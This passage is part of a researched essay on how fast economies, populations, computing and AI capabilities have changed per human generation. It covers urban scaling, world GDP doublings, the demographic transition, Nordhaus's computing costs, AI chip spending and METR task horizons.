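Most of the social quantities have exponents between 1.1 and 1.3, and 1.15 is typical. Some of these quantities are harmful, such as crime and new cases of AIDS, which fits Smith's view that the costs and benefits of crowding come together, in ancient settlements as in modern ones. People also walk faster in larger cities. Bettencourt and colleagues report an exponent of 0.09 for walking speed, so a tenfold increase in population goes with a 23% higher speed.

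They then ask what such scaling would do to a city's growth. Suppose it takes resources R per year to maintain one person and resources E to add another. Whatever the city produces beyond maintenance goes into growth, so

Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt)

Rearranged and divided by N, this gives the city's growth rate:

(1/N)(dN/dt) = (Y₀/E)N^(β−1) − R/E

If β is 1, N drops out of the right-hand side and growth is exponential. If β is below 1, the growth rate falls as the city gets larger, and the population levels off. If β is above 1, a larger city grows at a higher rate, which makes it larger still.

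A city in this last condition would reach an infinite size at a definite date. Take β = 1.15, leave out maintenance to keep the sum simple, and start with growth of 2% a year. The city doubles in 33 years. It is then growing at 2.2%, so the next doubling takes 30 years and the one after that 27. Every doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, and an endless series of such steps adds up to a finite time:

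t = 1/((β − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. In this example t is 333 years. The date is a finite-time singularity, and it marks the point by which the formula must have failed.

Real cities run short of resources well before then, and output per person may fall below what maintenance requires. If that happens, people leave or die, and because smaller cities produce less per person, the shortage gets worse. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that only a major innovation can prevent stagnation or collapse, by changing the values of Y₀, R and E so that a new cycle of growth begins.

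But each new cycle starts from a larger population. They estimate that the time to the next singularity is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). With β at 1.15, that time is about 30% shorter for a city ten times as large (1/10^0.15 = 0.71). Innovations therefore have to arrive sooner each time for growth to continue. Van der Leeuw likens the process to a Ponzi scheme, whose managers must bring in new money ever faster to pay those who have already joined.

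How soon is that in human terms? Bettencourt and colleagues interpret E/R as the time a person needs to become productive, which they take to be about 20 years. On that basis they arrive at roughly 50 years for a city of a million. The same formula gives 35 years for ten million and 29 for Jakarta, the largest city in the world with 42 million. It would take a city of about 1.3 billion people to bring the interval down to 17 years, the time it takes to raise and train a farm apprentice. So although the theory contains an infinity, the acceleration it predicts for actual cities is mild. (The innovations themselves would have to come somewhat earlier than these dates.)

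### How good is the evidence?

The exponents depend on how researchers draw city boundaries. Bettencourt and colleagues used commuting areas, which suit the study of economic life, but they say that better boundaries are needed. Jakarta has 42 million people under the United Nations' uniform definition, while the previous edition of *World Urbanization Prospects*, which used national definitions, projected 12 million for the same year. With β = 1.15, moving from the smaller figure to the larger should raise output per person by about 21%, but output per person would fall if the added suburbs were poorer than the centre. The definition also affects comparisons between countries. According to the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the familiar link between a country's income and its urban share is much weaker under the uniform definition than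 under national ones.

The choice of data also matters, because most of the series are American and the estimates elsewhere are less precise. For economic output in European Union cities, the exponent is 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.46. A city ten times larger would need its innovations 19% sooner at the lower end of that range and 65% sooner at the upper end. *A unified theory of urban living* (Bettencourt and West, 2010) also left open whether the economies of scale it describes hold in very fast-growing cities, such as those of China and India, for which data were poor or missing.

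A more basic difficulty is that nearly all the exponents come from comparing different cities in a single year, while the growth equation describes one city over time. New York produces more patents per person than a small town, but the town might not match it after growing to the same size. Inventive people may move to New York, raising its patent rate and lowering the rate in the places they left without anyone becoming more inventive. Supporting the theory would require following many cities for a long time. Bettencourt and colleagues did this only for New York's population, which grew in successively shorter bursts. An exponent of 1.09 fits those bursts well, but one city is not enough to show that the theory holds for cities in general.

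The equation also assumes that a city turns all its spare output into more inhabitants. This is close to the Malthusian logic of farming societies, but it describes rich societies poorly, where people spend most of the gains on themselves and have fewer children. A city can also stop growing without collapsing. More than 3,000 cities lost population between 2015 and 2025, including Mexico City, and the United Nations expects Tokyo to shrink from 33 million people to 31 million by 2050. Tokyo may stay rich and inventive as it shrinks.

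*Premodern Cities and the Wide Urban World* mainly criticises research on power laws in today's cities for lacking historical depth. Archaeologists have begun to add that history by estimating ancient populations from houses and settled areas, and output from the volume of monuments. In the Basin of Mexico before the Spanish conquest, larger settlements seem to have built more per person than smaller ones. This gives some support to the idea that superlinear scaling is a general feature of human settlement, since neither modern industry nor modern statistics could have produced the pattern.

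But if the pattern is so old, it cannot by itself explain why change sped up when it did. The formula gives an interval of 90 years, a little over three generations, for a Sumerian city of 20,000. Cities of that kind existed for thousands of years without any steady acceleration, presumably because disease and the cost of bringing in food and fuel offset the gains from their size. Innovation also began to speed up well before any city existed. Van der Leeuw, Lane and Read (2009), in *The Long-Term Evolution of Social Organization*, date a sharp increase to about 12,000 years ago, although they admit that their account is partly speculative. Larger cities may well help people to invent more, but how much this sped up change overall depended on whether energy, food and health allowed cities to grow.

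### How ways of life and devices spread

Portugali notes that farming and urban life took thousands of years to spread, while new communication gadgets spread in months. He attributes part of the difference to what people have to do to adopt each one. Every community that took up farming or built a city had to go through its own revolution in how people worked and lived together, whereas someone who buys a phone can keep the same house and job.

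The speed of change also depends on whom people learn from. Portugali draws on Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who distinguished between learning from parents and learning from neighbours of the same age or older. A technique that people learn only from their parents needs at least a generation for every step. If they can learn it from anyone nearby, thousands of people can pick it up before a child grows up.

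The contrast between millennia and months exaggerates the acceleration, because it compares a whole way of life with a single product. A phone is also of little use without the networks and power supplies that other people have spent decades building. The urbanisation of China is a fairer modern counterpart to the ancient spread of cities. It took decades, which is still far faster, and brought a change of this size within one working life.

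## When did the economy first outgrow human reproduction?

World product has steadily outgrown the world's population since the nineteenth century, but only in the 1950s did it first grow faster than the most that people could reproduce, about 4% a year. By one measure, its growth fell back below 4% after 1970. For most of the last two centuries, population could in principle have kept pace with output, and income per person rose because population grew more slowly than that.

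### The doublings of world product

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, De Long (1998) estimated world product back to prehistory by multiplying estimates of population and income per person. The table shows how long each doubling of world product took from the year 1, assuming steady growth between the dates he gives.

| Doubling ends about | Years taken | Generations | Growth rate per year |
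|---|---|---|---|
| 1040 | 1,040 | 39 | 0.07% |
| 1585 | 545 | 20 | 0.13% |
| 1773 | 188 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 1863 | 90 | 3.3 | 0.8% |
| 1904 | 41 | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 1941 | 37 | 1.4 | 1.9% |
| 1961 | 20 | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| 1976 | 15 | 0.6 | 4.7% |
| 1997 | 21 | 0.8 | 3.4% |

De Long had income figures only from 1820 onwards, so he inferred the incomes in the early rows. From 1820 until the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, and he used that relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. This method assumes the early world was Malthusian, so the resulting incomes cannot be evidence that it was. The doubling times are more reliable because most of the early growth was in population, on which the standard sources largely agree. De Long remarks that their agreement does not make them right. Between the years 1 and 1800, population rose 5.3-fold and inferred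 income per person 1.8-fold. Between 1800 and 2000, population rose sevenfold and income per person 8.5-fold.

The doubling that began in 1941 was the first to take less than a generation. To double in a generation of 27 years, output has to grow 2.6% a year. World product grew 2.4% a year in the 1940s and 4.6% in the 1950s, so its growth rate passed 2.6% around 1950. Growth also exceeded the reproductive ceiling, but only in the 1950s and in the 1960s, when it was 5.2%. It then slowed to 3.8% in the 1970s and a little over 3% in the 1980s and 1990s. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world product doubled again between 2000 and 2019, which works out at 3.7% a year.

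These figures leave out the benefit of new kinds of goods, which De Long adds in a second series. In that series, growth stays near or above 4% until 2000, and the average doubling time after 1950 is 15 years, the same as Hanson's figure for the end of the century. Even so, growth in the 1960s exceeded the ceiling by less than two percentage points.

### Britain's slow take-off

Britain industrialised first, and its income per person rose gradually. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) fits trend lines to annual estimates of output per person from 1270 to 1913. The estimates cover only England before 1700. The table's first row leaves out the jump at the Black Death, when plague killed nearly half the population and output per person settled about 40% higher.

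| Period | Growth in output per person, per year | Gain over one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 25% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 8% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 32% |

Broadberry (2022) explains in *British Economic Growth and Development* that during the spurt after 1663, population stagnated and then fell slightly, so each person had more land and capital to work with. A country can't keep getting richer that way, so Britain had not yet escaped the Malthusian economy. The economist Simon Kuznets reserved the term "modern economic growth" for population and income per person rising together. By that test, Britain began to escape in the early eighteenth century, but the gain from one generation to the next was only 8%, which would have been hard to notice. After 1822, people could expect to be about a third richer than their parents.

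Britain's total output grew faster than its output per person because the population was growing too. Trend growth in total output peaked in 1857 at 2.27% a year, which doubles output in 31 years. Even at its industrial height, Britain did not double its output within a generation. The Hutterite population of 1950 was growing almost twice as fast as the British economy did at that peak.

The exact starting date is uncertain. Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, guided by the account of the historians who compiled the data, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. A more flexible method gave a similar pattern, but its margins of error were so wide that the differences between periods were not statistically significant. In rival estimates by the economic historian Gregory Clark, incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. Bouscasse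 and colleagues estimate that productivity rose from 1600, by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The disagreement is mostly about the centuries before 1800, since wages rose sharply in the nineteenth century even in Clark's data.

### Why incomes rose while population grew

De Long's figures, again without new goods, show the same change for the world as a whole.

| Growth per year | World product | Population | Income per person |
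|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1950–1975 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 1975–2000 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Income per person grew fastest in the same quarter-century as population. Until 1975, faster output accounts for all of the rise in income growth, since population growth was working against it. Smaller families have mattered more since then. If output growth is the same, a fall in population growth from 2% to 1% a year leaves one percentage point more for income per person. (In practice some of that gain is lost, because there are also fewer workers.)

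In a Malthusian economy, population growth should have cancelled the gains, because more workers means less land for each. Bouscasse and colleagues find that land became much less important to production in Britain after 1760. Steam engines burned coal, so energy no longer had to come from woods and pasture, and an extra worker lowered wages less than before. They attribute much of the Industrial Revolution's faster output growth to this change, and therefore less of it to productivity.

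Births also responded weakly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, or 0.3 to 0.6 a year. If each doubling had the same effect, income would have to double between seven and thirteen times, at least a hundredfold rise, to lift population growth from zero to 4% a year. English output therefore only had to grow faster than people were actually reproducing, not faster than they biologically could.

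English wages hardly rose in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries because, according to Bouscasse and colleagues, rapid population growth still held them down. But after a plague before the Industrial Revolution, population took more than a century to recover half its loss, and by 1860 the equivalent time had lengthened to several hundred years. In the simple model of irrigation and births, with α at one half, about half of any income gain disappeared within one generation. The real process was at least four times slower, so improvements did not have to come very fast to raise incomes more quickly than population growth lowered them.

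### The demographic transition

Population growth finally fell because of the demographic transition, the fall of death rates and then of birth rates that accompanies rising income. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, gives an approximation for the growth rate at which a population settles if its birth and death rates stay constant:

r ≈ ln(πℓF) / T

Here F is the number of births per woman, π the share of babies who are girls (about 0.49), ℓ the chance that a girl survives to the average age of childbearing, and T the generation length. The product πℓF is the number of daughters per woman who survive to childbearing age.

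Suppose women have 4.5 children each and half of all girls survive. With T at 27 years, the population grows by about 0.4% a year. If survival then rises to 80% and births stay the same, growth increases to 2.1%. Births would have to fall to 2.8 per woman to bring growth back to 0.4%. These values are illustrative, but 4.5 is roughly the number of children Swedish women had before the transition.

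Sweden has the world's oldest national system of birth and death statistics. Life expectancy there was 32 years in 1800, 52 in 1900 and 80 in 2000. More than a quarter of babies died in their first year in 1800, compared with about three in a thousand in 2000. Births per woman began a lasting decline only in 1880, about three generations after deaths began to fall. Vogl calculates that births per woman had fallen far enough by 1917 to offset the longer lives.

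Most populations outside the West started with six or more births per woman, and death rates there had already fallen well below birth rates by 1950. Natural increase exceeded 2.5% a year at some point in all six non-Western regions that Vogl examines. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1%, about half the reproductive ceiling. It has since fallen to 0.83%.

Much of today's population growth comes from the large number of people born when families were bigger, who are now having children themselves. Worldwide, women need to average about 2.2 births to replace themselves and their partners, slightly more than the usual figure of 2.1, because children die more often in poor countries. The INED table has 2.23 births per woman, which by the formula above would eventually give growth of only 0.05% a year. A change in family size takes at least a generation to show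 its full effect on a population. In China, births fell below 2.1 per woman more than three decades ago, but deaths have outnumbered births only in the last few years.

### How far population may still grow

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% in projections made a decade earlier.

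The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). That is about 30 years, or one generation, before the United Nations' date. They estimate that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility for the first time, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). In recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the United Nations had projected, which favours the earlier peak, although a few years of low births may partly reflect women having children later.

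*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) avoids that problem by counting the children women have over their whole lives. Where this number has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. Payments to parents can raise births in a particular year without changing the lifetime total much. Two-thirds of people now live in countries with fewer than two births per woman.

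In a Malthusian economy, a shortfall in births corrected itself because fewer people on the land meant more food per head, and families then raised more children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that a modern economy has no such mechanism to bring births back to replacement. Singapore is rich, but its fertility rate fell to 0.87 births per woman in 2025. It has budgeted nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in 2026.

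### What would have happened if births had kept following income

Until the middle of the twentieth century, economic growth led to more growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Until 1950, population growth was roughly proportional to the number of people alive.

De Long's relationship gives a rough estimate of how fast population would have grown if people had kept responding to rising incomes as they once did. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra $1,165 of world income per person went with one more percentage point of population growth, and his inferred incomes put zero growth at about $360. At the 2000 world income of about $6,100 per person, population would have been growing by 4.9% a year, when it was actually growing by less than 2%. Growth would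 have hit the reproductive ceiling in the late 1980s. The calculation goes well beyond the incomes it is based on, and so many extra people would have held incomes down. Still, the old response would have reached the biological limit within about two generations of 1950, and people ended it long before that by having fewer children.

Higher output no longer leads to more people, which breaks one link in the feedback loop between population and output. World product has kept growing, but its growth has stopped accelerating. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* considers a profound slowdown likely if the earlier acceleration came from the number of people rather than the size of the economy, unless machines can do the work of the missing people. The economic record alone cannot separate the two causes, because population and output rose together for nearly all of it. Vogl reports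 calculations for the United States in which an ageing and shrinking population slows innovation and growth only slightly in the near term.

### Why people chose smaller families

Surveys support the view that people chose to have fewer children. Both within and between countries, births per woman have fallen along with the number of children women say they want. This evidence is imperfect because women usually answer after having some of their children and may be reluctant to call any of them unwanted. It is less clear why people wanted fewer children.

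Lower child mortality alone does not explain why families came to have fewer surviving children. Parents who lose fewer children have fewer births, but Vogl finds broad agreement that they do not have fewer surviving children. When smallpox vaccination reached Sweden, for example, births fell but the number of surviving children per family did not.

Modern contraception cannot have started the West's fertility decline, which mostly came before effective modern methods. In a recent trial in rural Burkina Faso, where women have about five children, free contraceptives had no effect on births. Programmes in Bangladesh, Ghana and Malawi that offered broader family planning services did reduce births moderately, perhaps because they also persuaded people to want smaller families. A Marginal Revolution post suggests that birth control may nonetheless have a delayed effect, because real access is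 harder to get than simple accounts imply.

Many economists explain falling birth rates by the costs and benefits of having children. As techniques improve, schooling pays better, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Women's wages also rise, so time spent on children means more lost pay. If this is right, technological change itself broke the link between output and population. Long Now Foundation's *Cities & Time* (2005) makes a blunter claim, that birth rates drop to replacement as soon as people move to town, because children are an asset in the countryside and a liability in the city.

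France fits these accounts badly. Births there began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before industrialisation and decades before deaths fell, and having fewer children then spread from around Paris to places with similar languages and cultures. The decline started where people had turned away from religion early and where the Revolution had forced a change in inheritance rules, so both ideas and material incentives seem to have played a part. Vogl summarises the present consensus as being that economic change altered how many children it made sense to have, while the spread of ideas determined when and where people acted on it.

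The latest declines are harder to explain in this way. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* notes that birth rates now fall faster, and at lower incomes, than they did in the countries that industrialised first. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest falls in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, whom schooling and high wages should influence least. They conclude that neither income, housing costs, childcare, women's education nor urbanisation explains the pattern. They conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

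## How fast does computing change in one human generation?

In the 27 years before 2006, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about five million. Over a generation of the same length, early millet growers in north China improved their yields by 1.7%. Growth in artificial intelligence (AI) has been even faster in recent years, but the economies that use this computing have grown at ordinary rates.

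### The cost of a calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of computing from 1850, when people did nearly all sums by hand, to 2006. One unit of computing power in his series is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. Early machines could do little but add, so he compared them by how fast they added. For later computers, he used standard sets of tasks, which grew harder as computers improved, and linked the results into one series.

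Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with almost all of the drop coming after the mid-1940s. In 1909 the calculator maker Burroughs reported that a clerk using one of its machines could add a column of figures six times as fast as by hand. But the machines were expensive, and a calculation on a typical device of 1900–1939 still cost about a fifth as much as one done by hand. Nordhaus thinks that calculation improved about as fast as the rest of the economy until the 1940s. His statistical tests date the shift to faster improvement to around 1944, when electronic machines were arriving.

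| Period | Years for the cost to halve | Fall in cost if that rate lasted 27 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 190,000-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 96,000-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 18,000-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 340-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 520-million-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 13-million-fold |

Nordhaus could not explain the slow period in the middle. Compounding the actual rates shows that the cost of computing fell about 24,000-fold between 1952 and 1979, and about five-million-fold between 1979 and 2006.

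The measured rate of improvement depends on the test. On a test designed for personal computers, performance for the same money improved by 52% a year in 1992–2002, compared with 62% in Nordhaus's own series (both are continuously compounded rates). Over a generation, that difference would compound to a factor of 15, which is still small compared with the total improvement of several million times. Nordhaus also thinks his series probably understates progress, because no early machine could have attempted most of what computers now do.

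### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a given area of chip had been doubling every year. He later expected slower growth, and the popular versions of Moore's law give a doubling every 18 months or every two years. With a doubling every two years, a generation contains 13.5 doublings:

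2^(27/2) = 2^13.5 ≈ 11,600

With a doubling every 18 months, a generation contains 18 doublings, which multiply to a factor of about 262,000. A six-month difference in the doubling time changes that factor more than twentyfold.

The cost of computing had been falling quickly for two decades before Moore's observation. In the 1980s and 1990s it fell faster than his law implies, since a computer's performance depends on more than how many transistors fit on a chip. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) took newer kinds of chip and rented computing into account and found that the cost was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. By then Moore's law was about 50 years old, so the trend had lasted nearly two generations.

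Computing crossed the training threshold early, when engineers who had trained on vacuum tubes had to learn a new technology in mid-career. Going by the dates of the machines in Nordhaus's data, someone born in 1939 was 3 when vacuum-tube computers appeared, 17 when transistors began to replace the tubes, and 32 when the first microprocessor put a whole processor on one chip. But the microprocessor has been the basic device for the 55 years since. Its price and speed have changed enormously without making everything a programmer knows obsolete, so workers have had to relearn much less than the fall in cost suggests.

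### Chips, agents and prices in AI

Training an AI model takes huge numbers of calculations on a large body of text or other data, and more calculations are needed each time somebody uses it. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that do this work. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated several trends in the growth of AI.

| What grows | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
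| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date, latest year | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type the designers have sold and converts them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. The nine-month doubling, published in October 2026, is slower than the growth in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next design reaches customers in large numbers.

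Agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Epoch AI estimates the capacity to run them by combining chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip does this work. In the year to mid-2026, this capacity grew much faster than the chips' raw arithmetic capacity, largely because newer chips suit the work better. A chip running a language model often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic.

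Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a model needs to reach a given result. It improves when researchers find better ways to train and run models, even if the chips stay the same. Prices give an indirect measure of it. Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model that reaches a given test score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score.

Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of the fall in price. But even in the fastest decade in Nordhaus's series, the cost of computing about halved each year. If chips had kept up that pace, they would still leave a factor of more than four unexplained in a ninefold fall, and better algorithms probably account for much of it. The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, so nobody can give a single rate.

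### The length of tasks

Chips and prices do not show what the models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this by how long a task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

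p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, and h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

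In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every 196 days across the whole series, which starts with models from 2019, and about every 131 days for models since 2023. A smaller, earlier set of tasks had given 165 days for models since 2023, so the choice of tasks matters a good deal. METR's newest assessment is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the assessment finds that the latest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The older tasks gave no reliable readings above 16 hours, so METR has added much longer ones, but most of the human times for these are estimates.

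The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks. An error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend line is higher but has the same slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR gave longer tasks to more skilled people.

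A steady doubling time also need not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer, and that claims of exponential improvement in ability need such a scale.

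The largest doubt is whether METR's trend applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and usually have answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the trend implied task lengths 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Faisal gives the workplace lengths as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam had to convert scores from another index to get the implied lengths, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is far too small to account for the gap.

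METR also found models weaker where the work calls for judgment. It asked them to design AI tests for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough. But the best model came close to the required standard, and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

### Why a nine-month doubling cannot last a generation

If the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter went on doubling every nine months, it would double 36 times in a generation:

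2^(27/0.75) = 2^36 ≈ 69 billion

Most of the recent growth in AI supercomputer performance has come from higher spending. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying them doubled every 13. Performance rose about 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought only about a third more computing each year. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles every 2.4 years, slightly slower than Moore's law, and would grow about 2,200-fold over 27 years. For performance to rise 69-billion-fold in that time, spending would have to rise 32-million-fold.

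Money would run out long before then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, Anthropic alone would be spending more than today's world product, roughly $120 trillion, within six years. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year. They would then need to borrow, raise new money or use up savings to keep spending at that rate.

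Electricity sets a limit too. AI computing already uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York. Starting from 20 gigawatts, the chips would need 32 million times as much power as today, even if the energy needed for each calculation also fell 2,200-fold in a generation. That is more than three times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Moore's law could last for two generations because it mainly made computing cheaper, so a buyer with the same budget got more computing every year. The nine-month doubling needs a budget that nearly doubles every year. Once budgets stop growing so fast, the doubling will slow towards the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

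If the task horizon started at a 40-hour week and doubled every 3.6 months, it would pass a full working year in about 20 months and 27 working years in a little over three years. Verifying the 27-year horizon by METR's usual method would take a generation, because it would mean timing a person on a task of that length.

### A fast sector in a slower economy

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) shows that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was only 2.1% higher in the same quarter than a year before.

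Part of the explanation is size. If a sector makes up a share s of the economy and grows at rate g₁ while everything else grows at g₂, the whole economy grows at

g = s·g₁ + (1 − s)·g₂

If a sector that makes up 1% of the economy doubles in a year while everything else grows by 2%, the whole economy grows by just under 3%. Nvidia's sales, at their latest rate, are about 0.4% of world product, even counting all of them as final output. Their doubling in a year added about 0.2% to world product.

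A sector's output can grow very fast without the sector becoming a larger part of the economy, if its price falls fast enough. At Nordhaus's rate for 1995–2006, the price of computing falls by 46% a year, so a firm that buys 84% more computing every year spends the same amount on it. Additional calculations are usually worth less to people, because they run the most useful ones first. AI chips' share of the economy is now rising, however, because the quantity sold is growing much faster than the price is falling.

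Other inputs also limit production. Suppose an engineering firm spends 20% of its working hours on calculations and the rest on site visits, client meetings and supervising construction. If a computer does all the calculations instantly and for free, the firm can produce 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much per hour. A faster computer would add nothing to this one-time gain of 25%. Only machines that could do some of the other 80% of the work would raise the limit.

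The history of computing fits this account. The cost of a calculation has fallen by tens of per cent a year since the mid-1940s, yet De Long estimates that world product grew by less than 6% a year in every decade of the twentieth century, even counting the benefit of new kinds of goods. Productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s, about ten years before Coyle and Hampton find that computing costs began to fall more slowly. Slower progress in computing hardware therefore can't have started the productivity slowdown. The latest productivity figures are weaker evidence about AI, because growth might have been lower without it and firms may need years to reorganise their work around it.

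### How quickly people adopt AI

Calculating machines took a long time to reach ordinary offices. Blaise Pascal built the first surviving one in 1642, and Nordhaus estimates that people had made fewer than 100 working machines by 1800. Punched cards controlled looms from 1804, but no census used them to count people until 1890, more than three generations later. Demand from offices then grew quickly, and the number of calculating machines ever made rose from about 1,500 in 1890 to 910,000 in 1920, doubling roughly every three years.

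AI has spread much faster in some professions. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before journal review) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The ratio of papers that acknowledged using AI to papers that did not therefore rose eightfold in four months, doubling every 40 days. The ratio of urban to rural people in China took about 14 years to double when it was rising fastest.

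These comparisons favor AI. Companies had to build, sell and deliver each calculator, whereas mathematicians can use AI on computers they already have, over internet connections that took decades to spread. Some authors may also have used AI long before they acknowledged it. Only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Changes deeper in the technology take longer, even among specialists. For example, new formats for storing numbers on AI chips took three to four years to come into wide use.

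Still, training a mathematician takes far longer than four months, so newly trained people can't have replaced their elders in that time. Nearly all the change must have come from mathematicians already at work, who either took up AI or became willing to admit using it.

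## How much of the speeding-up comes from the way it is measured?

The fastest changes in computing are also those measured over the shortest periods. Epoch AI tracked mathematicians' use of AI for four months, whereas the domestication of millet in north China took 4,000 years. Rates of change usually look higher over short intervals, and people remember recent inventions better than old ones. Both effects make technology seem to have sped up more than it has. But they cannot explain the growth of the world's population since 1700 or the fall in the cost of computing.

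### The interval effect

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, mostly from North America, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He used only simple dimensions, such as the length of an arrowhead or the thickness of a pot's wall. His unit was the darwin, which is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years. If a dimension averages x₁ at first and x₂ after Δt million years, then

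rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Arrowheads that lengthen from 30 to 33 mm in a century change at about 950 darwins.

Perreault found that the rate at which artefacts change is roughly proportional to Δt^(−0.6), where Δt is the interval over which the change is measured, so an interval ten times as long gives a rate about four times lower. If artefacts changed steadily, the rate would be the same over a year as over a millennium. The typical rate is 22,000 darwins over one year and 350 over a thousand years, a 63-fold difference that comes from the interval alone. These rates mean that a dimension typically changes by 2.2% in a year and by 42% in a thousand years. At the one-year rate, a 3 cm arrowhead that only got longer would reach 100,000 km in a thousand years.

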